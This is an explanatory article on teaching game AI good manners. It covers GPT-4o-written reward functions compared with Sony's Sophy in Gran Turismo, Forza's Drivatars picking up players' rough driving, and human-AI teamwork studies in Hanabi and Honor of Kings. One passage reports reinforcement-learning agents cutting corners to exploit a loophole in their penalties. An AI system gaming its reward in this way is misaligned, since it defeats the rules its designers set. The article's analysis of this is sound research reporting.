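
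GPT-4o's ideas varied little from run to run. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of its reward functions score recorded driving almost exactly as the best one did. They reweighted the final reward functions from two poor runs in this way and retrained the agents. One agent improved, while the other finished higher than before but hit more cars. Reward functions that agree almost perfectly about recorded driving can therefore still produce agents with different manners, presumably because training leads the agents into situations that the recordings don't cover.

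### How the agents compared with Sophy

Every test used the Lake Maggiore track and a Mercedes-AMG GT3 '16. Each agent started last and had four laps to pass 19 cars driven by the built-in AI. Ma and colleagues ran the full system and two reduced versions ten times each. One reduced version wrote a single reward function per round, as Text2Reward does, and the other had no human comments.

| Version | Runs within the conduct limits | Runs with a better average finish than Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the first car |
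|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The expert had more than 25 years' experience with Gran Turismo and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players, but was still well below the level of the champions Sophy raced in 2021.

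A language model can evidently help to produce an agent that competes with Sophy, but it doesn't do so reliably. The 243-metre figure comes from the best of ten runs, and seven of the ten finished no higher than Sophy on average. Ma and colleagues also say that searching over several reward functions per round clearly made the system more consistent than writing only one, but the evidence for this is weak. If both versions were equally reliable and two of the 20 runs failed, both failures would occur in the simpler version by chance about a quarter of the time.

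Human comments made a much bigger difference. Without them, seven runs in ten broke the conduct limits. GPT-4o could write plausible penalties from the phrase "good sportsmanship", but getting them right usually required comments from a person watching the agent. That person was one of the researchers, so the finished agents partly reflect one person's idea of good driving.

The comparison is a little unfair to the version without the person's comments. That version replaced them with a description of the agent by a language model, which was prompted not to judge any behaviour good or bad. GPT-4o therefore received a neutral report instead of criticism. A version that let the model criticise the driving might have done better.

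### Do the limits measure sportsmanship?

The researchers had taken the limits on contact time and time off the course from the worst of five Sophy agents. Limits set this way are fairly easy to meet, so ten passes out of ten don't prove that the new agents drove very cleanly. If the ten new agents were exactly as prone to contact as the five Sophy agents, the roughest of all 15 would be a Sophy agent a third of the time, and in those cases all ten new agents would pass. The result is therefore consistent with the new agents being cleaner than Sophy or only about as clean.

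The limits do contain some human judgement. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined Sophy's reward function over several years, so its agents probably make an acceptable amount of contact. But the limits preserve only the amount of contact, measured as time, regardless of who caused it or why.

All 200 reward functions discouraged collisions and leaving the track, so the agents had also trained to reduce what the limits measured. No panel of stewards or test drivers assessed the final agents, and the built-in cars can't give feedback about being crowded. The experiment therefore shows that the agents made little contact, but testing whether they were good sports would require racing them against people.

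Contact time alone can miss a lot, including the illegal shortcuts that led the researchers to limit time off the course. The instruction required the agents to obey the rules, the prompt defined a car as out of bounds if one tyre left the racing area, and every reward function penalised leaving the track. Some agents still cut corners to gain an advantage, so the penalty must have been smaller than the gain. The researchers had to notice this loophole before they could close it, and the same would be true of any other.

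### Can a model judge a race?

The system worked only if GPT-4.1 could recognise good driving, because its verdicts decided which agent went forward. It received 15-second video clips of the two agents driving, shown side by side at ten frames a second, along with data from the game. After it described each pair of clips, a language model read all the descriptions and chose the better agent. It could not call a tie.

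Five agents make ten pairs, and the system turned the ten verdicts into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each agent a score b, chosen so that the probability of agent i beating agent j is

e^bᵢ / (e^bᵢ + e^bⱼ).

Two agents with equal scores would each win half their comparisons, and an agent one point ahead would win about 73%. The agent with the highest score went on to the next round.

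The judge's input covered only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter, of races that lasted 10 to 30 minutes. The opening lap is a good place to look for contact, because the agent starts behind 19 cars. But an agent that behaved well early on and forced its way past on the final lap would still have been judged a good sport.

To check the verdicts, Ma and colleagues compared them with those of their ten human judges, who agreed with one another 78.54% of the time. The agents in this test were only half-trained, and the model's agreement with people depended on what it received:

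| What the model received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Video and data | 74.14% |
| Data only | 71.48% |
| Video only | 62.96% |

Given both the video and the numbers, the model agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other. If people find the right answer 88% of the time, as their agreement suggests, the model found it about 82% of the time. With only the video, which is all the people had, the model's figure falls to 67%. The model was judging mainly from the numbers, which may not include what a steward would look for on the screen.

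The verdicts covered speed as well as manners, and half-trained agents presumably differ a lot in skill, so a judge that looked only at race positions might have agreed with people quite often. A better test would use pairs of agents that finish in the same place and differ only in how they treat other cars. It would also be worth trying newer models, because GPT-4.1 is old and was weak at video.

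### Drifting and driving backwards

Ma and colleagues also gave the system two stranger requests, racing in reverse as fast as possible and drifting as much as possible, and reminded it each time to obey the usual rules. The people who watched the results judged that a single run was enough for each request, though the researchers could not say whether the agents were reversing or drifting as well as possible.

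These requests sound harder than good sportsmanship, but they are much easier to check. Anyone can see within a second whether a car is going backwards, without having to decide who is at fault.

GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) describes how developers might use the method to create dozens of driving personalities, or how players might give an AI driver instructions in plain language. It also notes that this is research and that Polyphony has announced no such feature. Each new sentence currently requires days of training. Capobianco and colleagues' adjustable agent can change its style without retraining, but only in ways its designers defined in advance.

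### Learning the weights from people's choices

If GPT-4o's reward functions differed mainly in their weights, a studio could leave the components alone and concentrate on the weights. Muslimani and colleagues took roughly this approach in 2026, without a language model. They first asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights by hand for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners could see the alignment coefficient and 20% of the time when they could not. Even with the coefficient, practitioners adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

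The researchers therefore had a computer find the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient called Soft-TAC. It is the average, over all the recorded preferences, of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards for the two recordings, y is 1 if the person preferred recording 1 and −1 if they preferred recording 2, and α sets how sensitive the measure is to the difference between the rewards. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1. When the reward function strongly contradicts a preference, a small change in the weights therefore makes almost no difference to the measure, so that preference has little effect on the fitted weights.

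Soft-TAC stops a few mistaken preferences from cancelling out the rest. In Gran Turismo 7, the researchers used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to set the weight on progress for a car driving alone. A standard method lowered the weight from 1.0 to 0.5, because the comparisons it could not satisfy cancelled out the others. Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 seconds to 270.7.

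For etiquette, the same property is a danger. The researchers point out that some preferences cannot be satisfied because they depend on context that the reward components leave out. Suppose an expert prefers one driver because that driver left a rival room, but the only adjustable components are collisions and overtaking. There may be no pair of weights that reproduces the expert's choice, and Soft-TAC will treat that choice much like a misclick. A language model that writes code could at least add a component for leaving room, if someone told it that one was missing.

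## Do agents that learn from players also learn their bad habits?

Imitation learning spares developers from having to write a formula for good manners, but it can pass on players' bad manners too.

In its basic form, imitation learning raises the probability that the agent gives to the actions people took. Suppose that drivers reached the same situation 100 times, and that they rammed the car in front 5 times and braked 95 times. If p is the agent's probability of ramming, training looks for the p that maximises

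5 log p + 95 log(1 − p),

which is 0.05. So the agent that fits the recordings best rams exactly as often as people did. It earns nothing for discovering a new loophole, but it has no reason to give up an old one.

Even a low rate of ramming per corner can make ramming likely over a race. If the copy rams at 5% of corners and each corner is independent of the others, the chance that it rams at least once in 20 corners is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

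A developer could instead make the agent always choose the most common action. This agent would never ram, since braking is much more common. But if 60% of players cut a chicane, the agent would cut it on every lap. All the opponents would also drive alike, which defeats one of the main purposes of copying people.

### How Forza's Drivatars learned

The main commercial example of imitation in racing is Forza, Microsoft's series of driving games. Its computer opponents, called Drivatars (short for "driving avatars"), date from the first Forza Motorsport in 2005. Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge, England, devised the original system, according to a 2014 Xbox Wire article on *Forza Horizon 2*. The system took data from people's driving, applied it to the course and its conditions, and operated the car through a virtual controller.

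The first Drivatar system learned driving lines with a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates its own uncertainty, according to Dexerto's report on a 2020 Ars Technica interview with Forza's Dan Greenawalt. Learning took place on the player's console until 2013, when Forza Motorsport 5 moved it to Microsoft's servers. Each Drivatar still learned from its owner, but the system now also learned from everyone with a connected console. Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013) reports that its reviewer needed almost an hour of racing to establish a profile. A player's Drivatar could then race in friends' games and earn its owner credits for car upgrades.

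Bill Giese was a creative director at Turn 10, the Microsoft studio that made Forza Motorsport. In the 2015 GamesRadar+ article *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird*, he said the system recorded, among other things, how late people braked, how they used the throttle and how they reacted to cars around them. Turn 10 pooled this data.

Opponents that each copy one player can spread bad driving less evenly across races than opponents that all copy the average player. Suppose one player in ten rams at half of all corners and the rest never ram, so the average rate is 5%. A race of 20 corners against ten opponents then has ten rammings on average under either method. If every opponent copies the average player, practically every race contains some ramming. If each opponent copies a different player chosen at random, 35% of races have none, and the rest average about 15 rammings. Copying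 individuals also lets players learn which named opponents to avoid.

Drivatars only partly copied their owners' driving. PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff, the AI is what makes Forza Motorsport* reports that the cars in earlier Forza games followed lines designers had drawn by hand, about three per circuit in Forza Motorsport 7. Dexerto adds that Turn 10 combined learned behaviour with ordinary programmed rules. A Drivatar that hit another car might therefore have been following its owner's example, a designer's line or a rule.

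### Where the rough driving came from

Microsoft at first presented rough driving as part of the appeal. It promised on Xbox Wire that opponents would differ as real drivers do, and that some might bounce off the player's car in tight turns. By the following year, Turn 10 was letting players turn down the aggression.

Giese blamed much of it on people who played the career mode, in which a player races alone against Drivatars. He told GamesRadar+ that these players "don't give a crap who's there" and would do whatever it took to win, including hitting other cars side-on and using the rewind feature to undo their mistakes. People who mostly raced others online generated "cleaner" Drivatars, but encountered the rougher ones when they tried the career mode.

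Career players had little reason to be polite, because their opponents were programs. Turn 10 used recordings of their driving to determine how agents would behave towards people. Even a driver who was always polite to human rivals could teach an agent to ram people by ramming computer-controlled cars.

Some of the collisions had other causes. Greenawalt, the game director of Forza Motorsport 5, said of the Drivatar in 2013, "We didn't train it to run into you." ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* reported that he had found many players cutting in front of a Drivatar and slamming on the brakes. A player who does this may well describe the collision as an unprovoked attack.

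Inexperience was another cause. Forza Motorsport 6 introduced heavy rain and puddles in 2015, but its first Drivatars had learned on dry circuits, and Turn 10 expected some odd driving. Cilan and Özgövde describe this as a general weakness of imitation learning, which often struggles in situations the recordings do not cover. A Drivatar that slides into another car on a wet bend may not have copied anyone's bad habit.

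The first Drivatars in Forza Motorsport 6 came from Forza Motorsport 5, the Forza Horizon games and Turn 10's own staff. The Horizon games take place in open country, where leaving the road to save time is part of the fun. According to Xbox Wire, Horizon 2's Drivatars focused less on precise braking than on driving aggressively and taking shortcuts. They also began to find their own shortcuts, which pleased the developers. On a circuit, the same habit would be cheating. Turn 10 may have kept these tendencies out of the circuit game, but the example shows how agents can learn bad habits from acceptable driving when a studio reuses recordings from one game in another.

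Copying only fast drivers would not have kept out bad habits. Forza Motorsport 5 had seven difficulty levels, which Greenawalt said also came from real people's driving. He described fast drivers as smoother and usually cleaner, but also more inclined to cut corners. Engadget's reviewer found that opponents became more aggressive above the normal difficulty. These descriptions could both be right if "aggressive" meant hard to pass. But a driver's speed is a poor guide to whether they would give back a place after an accidental nudge.

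### What Turn 10 stopped Drivatars from doing

Turn 10 added limits at different stages of the process:

| Introduced | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No learning from driving backwards or spinning in circles | In the recordings |
| 2015 | An option to limit aggression | In the race, for players who turned it on |
| By 2020 | No deliberate contact by strangers' Drivatars | In the race |

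The first limit was the easiest to enforce, because a game can detect which way a car is going without judging the driver's intentions. Greenawalt explained that players would obviously think of teaching their Drivatars such tricks, so the system was not even allowed to record those tricks.

Fans had requested the 2015 option, according to Gamereactor's *Forza Motorsport 6* and Softpedia's *Players can choose less violent AI for their competitors*. Greenawalt promised that the Drivatars would keep their humanity but "won't drive like jerks". According to Forza Support's *Difficulty Assists and Drivatars*, turning the option on prevents blocking and sideswiping, and turning it off lets Drivatars behave as they have learned to.

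Sideswiping is a foul, but blocking is often fair. The option reduced both, so a player who used it to get cleaner opponents also got opponents that defended less. It did not make Drivatars better at judging when a block is fair.

Dexerto reports that when players met Drivatars from outside their circle of friends online, those Drivatars could not hit them deliberately, however rough their owners were, because some players hate contact. People may take a shove as a joke from a friend but as an insult from a stranger. Recordings of the car's movements would not show that difference, so the studio had to supply it as a rule.

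### What happened when the copying stopped

Turn 10 stopped having its AI drivers imitate players in the 2023 game Forza Motorsport. Its creative director, Chris Esaki, said in a broadcast that July that the team had "ripped it all out". Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* quotes him explaining that if someone drove "like a little hooligan", this would come through in the game and other people would end up racing unsafe drivers.

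The new Drivatars still used friends' names and cars, but not their driving. *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive* (Esaki, 2023) describes an AI with two parts, a driving line and a controller that steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. To find the fastest line, the computer drove each track 26,000 times. In Turn 10's demonstration at Maple Valley, the new AI, using the same car, was 13 seconds faster than the hardest opponents in Forza Motorsport 7.

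Besides addressing bad manners, Turn 10 wanted the change to let Drivatars match the fastest human drivers without tricks such as rubber banding, in which a game secretly alters cars to keep a race close. According to Dexerto, Forza did this by adding weight to computer-driven cars that got too far ahead. Esaki wrote that such tricks often caused collisions, so even if the new Drivatars drove more cleanly, imitation may have caused only part of the earlier trouble.

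The new Drivatars had bad habits of their own. Before an update in February 2024, Turn 10 Studios was testing fixes for cars bunching up at the first corner and looking for ways to make them stick less aggressively to the racing line. More than a year later, Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) acknowledged that Drivatars in traffic could still collide, leave the track and merge awkwardly when returning to their ideal line. The studio then trained them on several lines of traffic at once, so that they had a sensible alternative when another car was in the way.

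These problems have little to do with badly behaved players. The fastest line around an empty track contains no information about other drivers, so a car that always follows it will cut across anyone alongside. When Turn 10 discarded its players' recordings, it lost examples of ramming but also examples of players driving next to one another. It published no collision figures for the old and new systems, so outsiders can't tell which loss mattered more.

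### The case of bowie knife99

Forza Horizon 6, from Microsoft's other Forza studio, Playground Games, came out in May 2026. Players soon singled out one Drivatar, bowie knife99, for ramming them. Windows Central reported that some shared clips of themselves running it off the road in revenge.

The evidence doesn't show that the Drivatar copied a very rude person. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* says that many of the game's Drivatars are based on real players and that the developers coded others. According to an unsigned summary from Game Industry Library, the game's Drivatars use no human driving data and only borrow players' names and liveries. If that is right, we can't infer anything about a player's driving from a Drivatar that has their name.

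Playground's fixes suggest more ordinary causes. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) record a June adjustment to the Drivatars' difficulty, and PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage* noted that the same update fixed a problem with their behaviour at race starts. A month later, Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026) listed a reduction in "excessive AI collisions on corner entries". None of these changes concerned one named driver. Players could have blamed one name for a fault that many Drivatars shared, either because it appeared in more races than others or because they simply remembered it.

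Microsoft merged its two Forza studios in September 2026, which effectively ended Turn 10, according to *The face of Forza has retired* (Harrison-Lord, 2026).

The players' revenge could make ramming more common in any game that does learn from its players. Suppose people ram polite opponents at 5% of corners, and when opponents ram them, they add half of that rate to their own. The first copies ram at 5%, so the people who race them ram at 7.5%. Copies of those people bring the rate to 8.75%, and it eventually settles at 10%, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. Players would then ram twice as often as they did at the start, although their temperaments hadn't changed. If people added the full rate instead of half, ramming would keep increasing until something else stopped it.

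### Is common behaviour a norm?

Before Forza Motorsport 5 came out, Operation Sports quoted an interview in which Greenawalt gave the example of brake-checking, which means braking suddenly when another car is close behind. He said that if 300,000 of a million people do it, the system learns that people do it and where, without needing the term for it.

A strength of imitation is that it can pick up the unofficial conventions that D'Agostino called a game's ethos, which are visible only in how people play. An agent that copies players could learn that drivers tolerate light contact in the crowd after a start but not on an open straight, even if no steward could state the threshold. Someone would have to notice this convention before adding it to a reward function.

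But the count shows only what drivers did, not whether the others accepted it. The recordings would look the same whether brake-checking was a custom that everyone expects or a nasty trick that 300,000 people play on the rest. This was Simon's objection to treating convention as a standard, and it is stronger here because the count leaves out most of the people who suffer from a bad habit.

The reactions of the drivers on the receiving end would be better evidence. A studio could check whether drivers who have just been brake-checked are more likely to retaliate, report the other driver or leave the race. If one driver in fifty quits after a brushed door and one in five after a brake-check, the two are clearly not equally acceptable, even if they are equally common. Career races against computer-controlled drivers provide none of this evidence, because no person is on the receiving end.

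Good manners can also be too rare for an agent to learn by copying average driving. Suppose an accidental nudge gains a driver a place in one race out of 20, and half of drivers then give the place back. The courtesy appears in only one race in 40, so the agent may hardly ever encounter it, even though it is the sort of conduct a studio hopes to get from players' recordings.

### What filtering assumes

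The obvious remedy is to remove the bad driving from the data before training. Reversing and spinning in circles were easy to filter out, but filtering out collisions requires information about who was at fault, which Sony AI's engineers also lacked.

Turn 10 faced that question in Forza Race Regulations, its penalty system for human drivers. The studio's simulation team said in Turn 10 Studios' *In the Garage*, a question-and-answer session from September 2024, that players sometimes produced more than a million collisions a day. The model that judged fault depended on examples people labelled by hand. Watching ten seconds of video for each of a million collisions would take about 2,800 hours, or a day's work for roughly 350 people, so a studio can label only a small sample and must rely on a model for the rest.

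Even a good filter leaves a noticeable amount of bad driving. If 100,000 recorded corners include 5,000 rammings, a filter that removes 90% of the rammings and nothing else leaves 500 in 95,500 recordings, or about 0.5%. An agent that copied the filtered driving would ram at least once in about 10% of 20-corner races, instead of 64% without the filter. But a player who faced ten such agents would still see at least one ramming in about 65% of races.

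A stricter filter could remove every recording that contains contact, whoever caused it. This would also discard recordings of careful drivers who were hit by others, including their examples of how to recover. If the filter instead deletes only the second in which the cars touch, the agent still learns the reckless lunge that caused the collision and will end up hitting other cars.

A studio can avoid that problem by selecting training data by driver instead of by moment. It might copy only people with a high sportsmanship rating, but this assumes that they meet the same situations as everyone else. Some drivers keep a clean record by racing closely with great skill, and others by letting everybody past. An agent that copied the second group would be as timid as the early Sophy.

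A studio could also keep the bad recordings but label them. Cilan and Özgövde describe work by Farhang and colleagues on a third-person shooter, in which one network learned from many players, with a marker identifying each player, so that it could reproduce their different ways of aiming and moving. In a racing game, such a network could learn car control from everyone, and the studio could then set it to drive only like people whom stewards had approved. This would work only if the network learned manners separately from skill, and a polite driver's marker might not help much in a situation that driver had never faced.

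A studio could also use far fewer recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of recordings because their policy learned to drive mainly by self-play, and the recordings were used to restrain it. Racing may need more, since the drivers are competing. But stewards could watch all of a few hours of racing and discuss every incident, which no studio could do with recordings from a million players.

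## What do people expect of a learned teammate?

People expect more of a teammate than of an opponent, because a team succeeds only if its members can work out what the others will do. A driver can enjoy racing a car without knowing its plans, as long as it leaves room and doesn't ram anyone. But if a player can't tell whether an agent teammate is about to defend the base, both may go there, or neither. The player will send the agent signals, such as requests for help, and expect it to take them into account. Players also want something worthwhile to do, so a teammate strong enough to win without them can spoil the game.

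Researchers' questionnaires reflect these expectations. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played the cooking game Overcooked with trained agents, then rated each agent on several qualities, including whether it adapted to them, whether it was consistent and whether it "frequently got in my way".

Wurman and colleagues cited a study of a cooperative card game when they wrote that people expect agents to conform to behavioural norms. In that study, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would rather play with a learned partner or a rule-based one.

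### One hint, two meanings

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Their score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to give a hint. The player giving a hint points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third.

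Hints are scarce, so experienced players read more into them than their literal content. Suppose Ana and Ben's red stack has reached 1, and Ben holds one red card, a 2. Ana tells him that card is red. Taken literally, the hint gives Ben only the colour. If the 1 on the stack is the only red card he can see, his card could be any of nine: two each of the 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, and the single 5. Only the two 2s would fit, so playing it would have a 2/9 (22%) chance of success. But Ana would be unlikely to use a token on a card he couldn't play yet, so by convention the hint means "play this now", and Ben plays the card and scores.

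Now suppose an agent takes Ana's place. Siu and colleagues mention that some agents trained by a method called Other-Play use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". Ben's only red card is now a 4, in second position, and his fifth card is useless. To get him to discard it, the agent points out his red card. Ben follows the human convention and plays the 4, which loses a life and leaves the useless card in his hand. The mistake happens because he and the agent follow different conventions, though both are sensible.

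Such codes arise in self-play because any code works when the partner is a copy that shares it. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored slightly more than zero together. Other-Play tries to prevent this by making agents robust to arbitrary choices that a partner might make differently. According to figures Siu and colleagues collected, an Other-Play agent averaged 24.1 points with a copy of itself, 22.5 with separately trained agents and 15.8 with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

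### A good score with a disliked partner

Siu and colleagues recruited 29 people to play three games with a learned agent, Other-Play, and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. The participants did not know which agent was which, and the order varied. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but participants preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about matters such as trust, reliability and mutual understanding. They were divided on an eighth question, about mental workload. Their comments suggest that some found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One complained of giving it information that "he just throws away".

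The people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent make the point most clearly. Their totals over three games, out of a possible 75, were:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |

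Participant 20 scored twice as many points with the agent they liked less. The comparison of average scores is weaker evidence, because it could easily fail to show a real difference between the agents when 29 people each played a few games with randomly shuffled decks.

The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged the Other-Play agent much more negatively than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. Novices have fewer expectations of how a partner will play, so the agent has less chance to disappoint them.

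The study compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it could not show that people dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with eight agents and 241 people. Participants gave some of the highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning. First-level agents of this kind learn to interpret a partner's past actions only by their literal content, and agents at each later level learn to read a little more into them. Learned agents can therefore be popular partners if their training discourages private codes.

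The team's score was again only weakly related to how much people liked an agent. With a randomly moving agent excluded, the correlation between the score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent should have known the card would not fit. The researchers estimate that ratings fall by 9 points out of 35 for each additional 1% of moves in which an agent discards a card it should know is playable. That figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves.

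### What a readable partner is worth

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to measure how much people get from a hint beyond its literal content. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. In the example above, this is 7/9 for Ben's red card. They then subtracted the actual failure rate:

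convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

They applied this to recorded games between people and three rule-based agents. Based on the literal information, 38% to 41% of people's plays would be expected to fail, so that information was about equally good with each agent. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with an agent that gives informative hints but doesn't reason about intent, and only 14.4% with the better of the two agents that choose hints to get the person to take a particular action. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the researchers also found the difference when comparing the same person's games with different agents.

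A large gap doesn't prove that the partners share a convention, because a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a large gap. But the practical benefit to the person holding the cards is the same in both cases. When a racing car's behavior is legible, the driver alongside can more easily avoid a crash. In Hanabi, legibility is most of what a partner can offer, because players learn about their own cards only through each other.

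### Teammates that share their plans

Hanabi severely limits communication, but most team games let players signal to each other. In Tencent's Honor of Kings, two teams of five compete to destroy each other's crystal, and players share their plans by dragging a signal button to a place on a small map. The best existing agents fought better than the top 1% of players, but human teammates found their plans hard to follow.

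In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave agents and people a shared format for plans. Each plan, such as "come and kill the dragon", has a place, a task and a time limit. The researchers divided the map into 144 squares and set the limit at 20 seconds, in which people complete about 80% of such plans.

They trained three networks in turn. The first learned from people's signals which plan a person would send in each situation, so that the agent's own signals would make sense to its teammates. The second learned to carry plans out. Besides the usual rewards of the game, it received

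dₜ − dₜ₊₁

at each step, where d is the agent's distance from the chosen place, so it gained by approaching and lost by moving away. The third network learned to compare all the plans on offer, including the agent's own, and choose the most valuable. In estimating a plan's value, it gave rewards earned after arrival twice the weight of rewards earned on the way.

The agent can therefore turn down a request. Even when it accepts one, it uses the player's signal only to decide where to go, then does whatever its training favours there. A player who asks for help with the dragon will usually get it, but the agent is not guaranteed to attack the dragon.

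Thirty experienced players tested the agents, half of them from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%. They did not know which type of agent they had as teammates, and their opponents were always a team of agents that did not communicate. The human-agent teams won these shares of their matches:

| Type of agent | One top-30% player, four agents | One top-1% player, four agents | Three top-1% players, two agents |
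|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores signals | 23% | 42% | 8% |
| Follows a plan chosen at random | 5% | 28% | 3% |
| Follows the most valuable plan | 37% | 54% | 18% |

The agents that chose at random did worse than those that ignored everybody, so responding to signals helps only if the agent can tell a good plan from a bad one. The most successful agents followed 73% of the top players' signals and 61% of other players'. Top players followed 75% of one another's signals and 79% of these agents'. Since even top players ignored a quarter of one another's signals, a good teammate evidently doesn't have to follow every one.

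Participants also rated these agents highest. But the same agents won the most matches, so the study can't show how much of their appeal came from the communication rather than from winning.

### Rewarding the agent for helping

A later experiment with Honor of Kings did separate the two. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a skilled agent may leave its human teammate with little to do. In its example, a person and an agent are on opposite sides of an obstacle, with a coin to collect, and only the agent can move the obstacle. If the agent pushes the obstacle aside and takes the coin, the team succeeds but the person has done nothing. If it pulls the obstacle back towards itself, the person can collect the coin.

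Before their tests, the researchers surveyed the 30 participants about what they wanted from a match. The most popular goal was a high individual performance score, which received more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in the action, have highlight moments and collect resources.

The simplest way to build these goals into training is to add the player's results to the agent's own reward:

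total = G + αG_H.

G is the agent's usual long-run reward, G_H is a similar total for the player's goals, and α sets how much the player's goals count. But the agent gets credit for everything the player achieves, whether or not it helped. In tests where a program stood in for the player, an agent trained this way followed its partner around for the whole match, and its team won far less often.

The researchers' solution was to reward the agent only for its contribution. They first trained a network to predict how well the player would do alongside ordinary agents. The gain from an action is then

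gain = the player's expected results after the action − the predicted results with ordinary agents.

If the prediction is 6 points and the player can expect 8 after the agent helps, the gain is 2. If the player would have earned 8 anyway, the gain is 0. Training then subtracts the average gain from helpful actions in that situation. If that average is 1.5, the first action scores 0.5 and the second scores −1.5.

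Subtracting the predicted results can't by itself change which action is best, because they are the same for every action in a given situation. The researchers also filtered out cases in which the agent gave no help, and this may explain much of the improvement over the cruder version. They kept half of the agent's training matches free of human partners to preserve its skill at winning.

In the tests with people, each participant joined four agents of one type, again without knowing which:

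| Average result | Top 1%, ordinary agents | Top 1%, helpful agents | Top 30%, ordinary agents | Top 30%, helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Individual score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |

The weaker players with helpful agents did better on all four personal goals than the top players with ordinary agents, partly because the helpful agents gave things up. In one match, a helpful agent let the player kill a monster and collect the reward, while an ordinary agent in the same position competed for the kill.

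The training rewarded the personal results, so they had to improve if it worked at all. The players' opinions are better evidence because the training did not use them. Participants rated the helpful agents higher overall, as well as for reasonable behaviour, the help they gave and the experience of playing. One top player said getting this help was "amazing".

It is less certain that players win less often with helpful agents. Each group had 15 players who played 20 matches each. If they split their matches evenly between the two kinds of agent, each win rate comes from 150 matches, and the two groups together won 129 of 300 matches with ordinary agents and 115 of 300 with helpful ones. Chance could easily produce that difference. However, the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated matches, so helpful agents probably do reduce it by a small amount.

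In both games, players' satisfaction with a teammate did not match how well they did with it. Hanabi players disliked a partner that helped them score well, and Honor of Kings players preferred teammates with whom they won slightly less often.

This kind of help is harder to arrange when a team has several people, because a monster left for one player is unavailable to another. These tests had only one person on each team. Players also differ in how much they want to win. The researchers tried a switch that makes the agent help with personal goals only when it rates the team's prospects above a threshold, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

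### Can people learn an agent's habits?

People get used to odd teammates, so it may be unfair to judge an agent after three games. Hanabi's human conventions are not obvious to beginners either, but a community of players publishes and teaches them, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) note in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*. Some of these conventions use hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. When people played a card straight after a colour hint of this kind, it failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. For the most advanced off-belief agents, the figure was 14 points. A code such as "red means discard your fifth card" is therefore not too indirect for people to learn, but nobody has taught it to them.

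There is good evidence that people adapt to a consistent partner. In the first Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of games to the second. For *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) recruited 150 people to play a version of The Mind with rule-based partners. The two players hold numbered cards and must play them all in ascending order without communicating, so the only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits.

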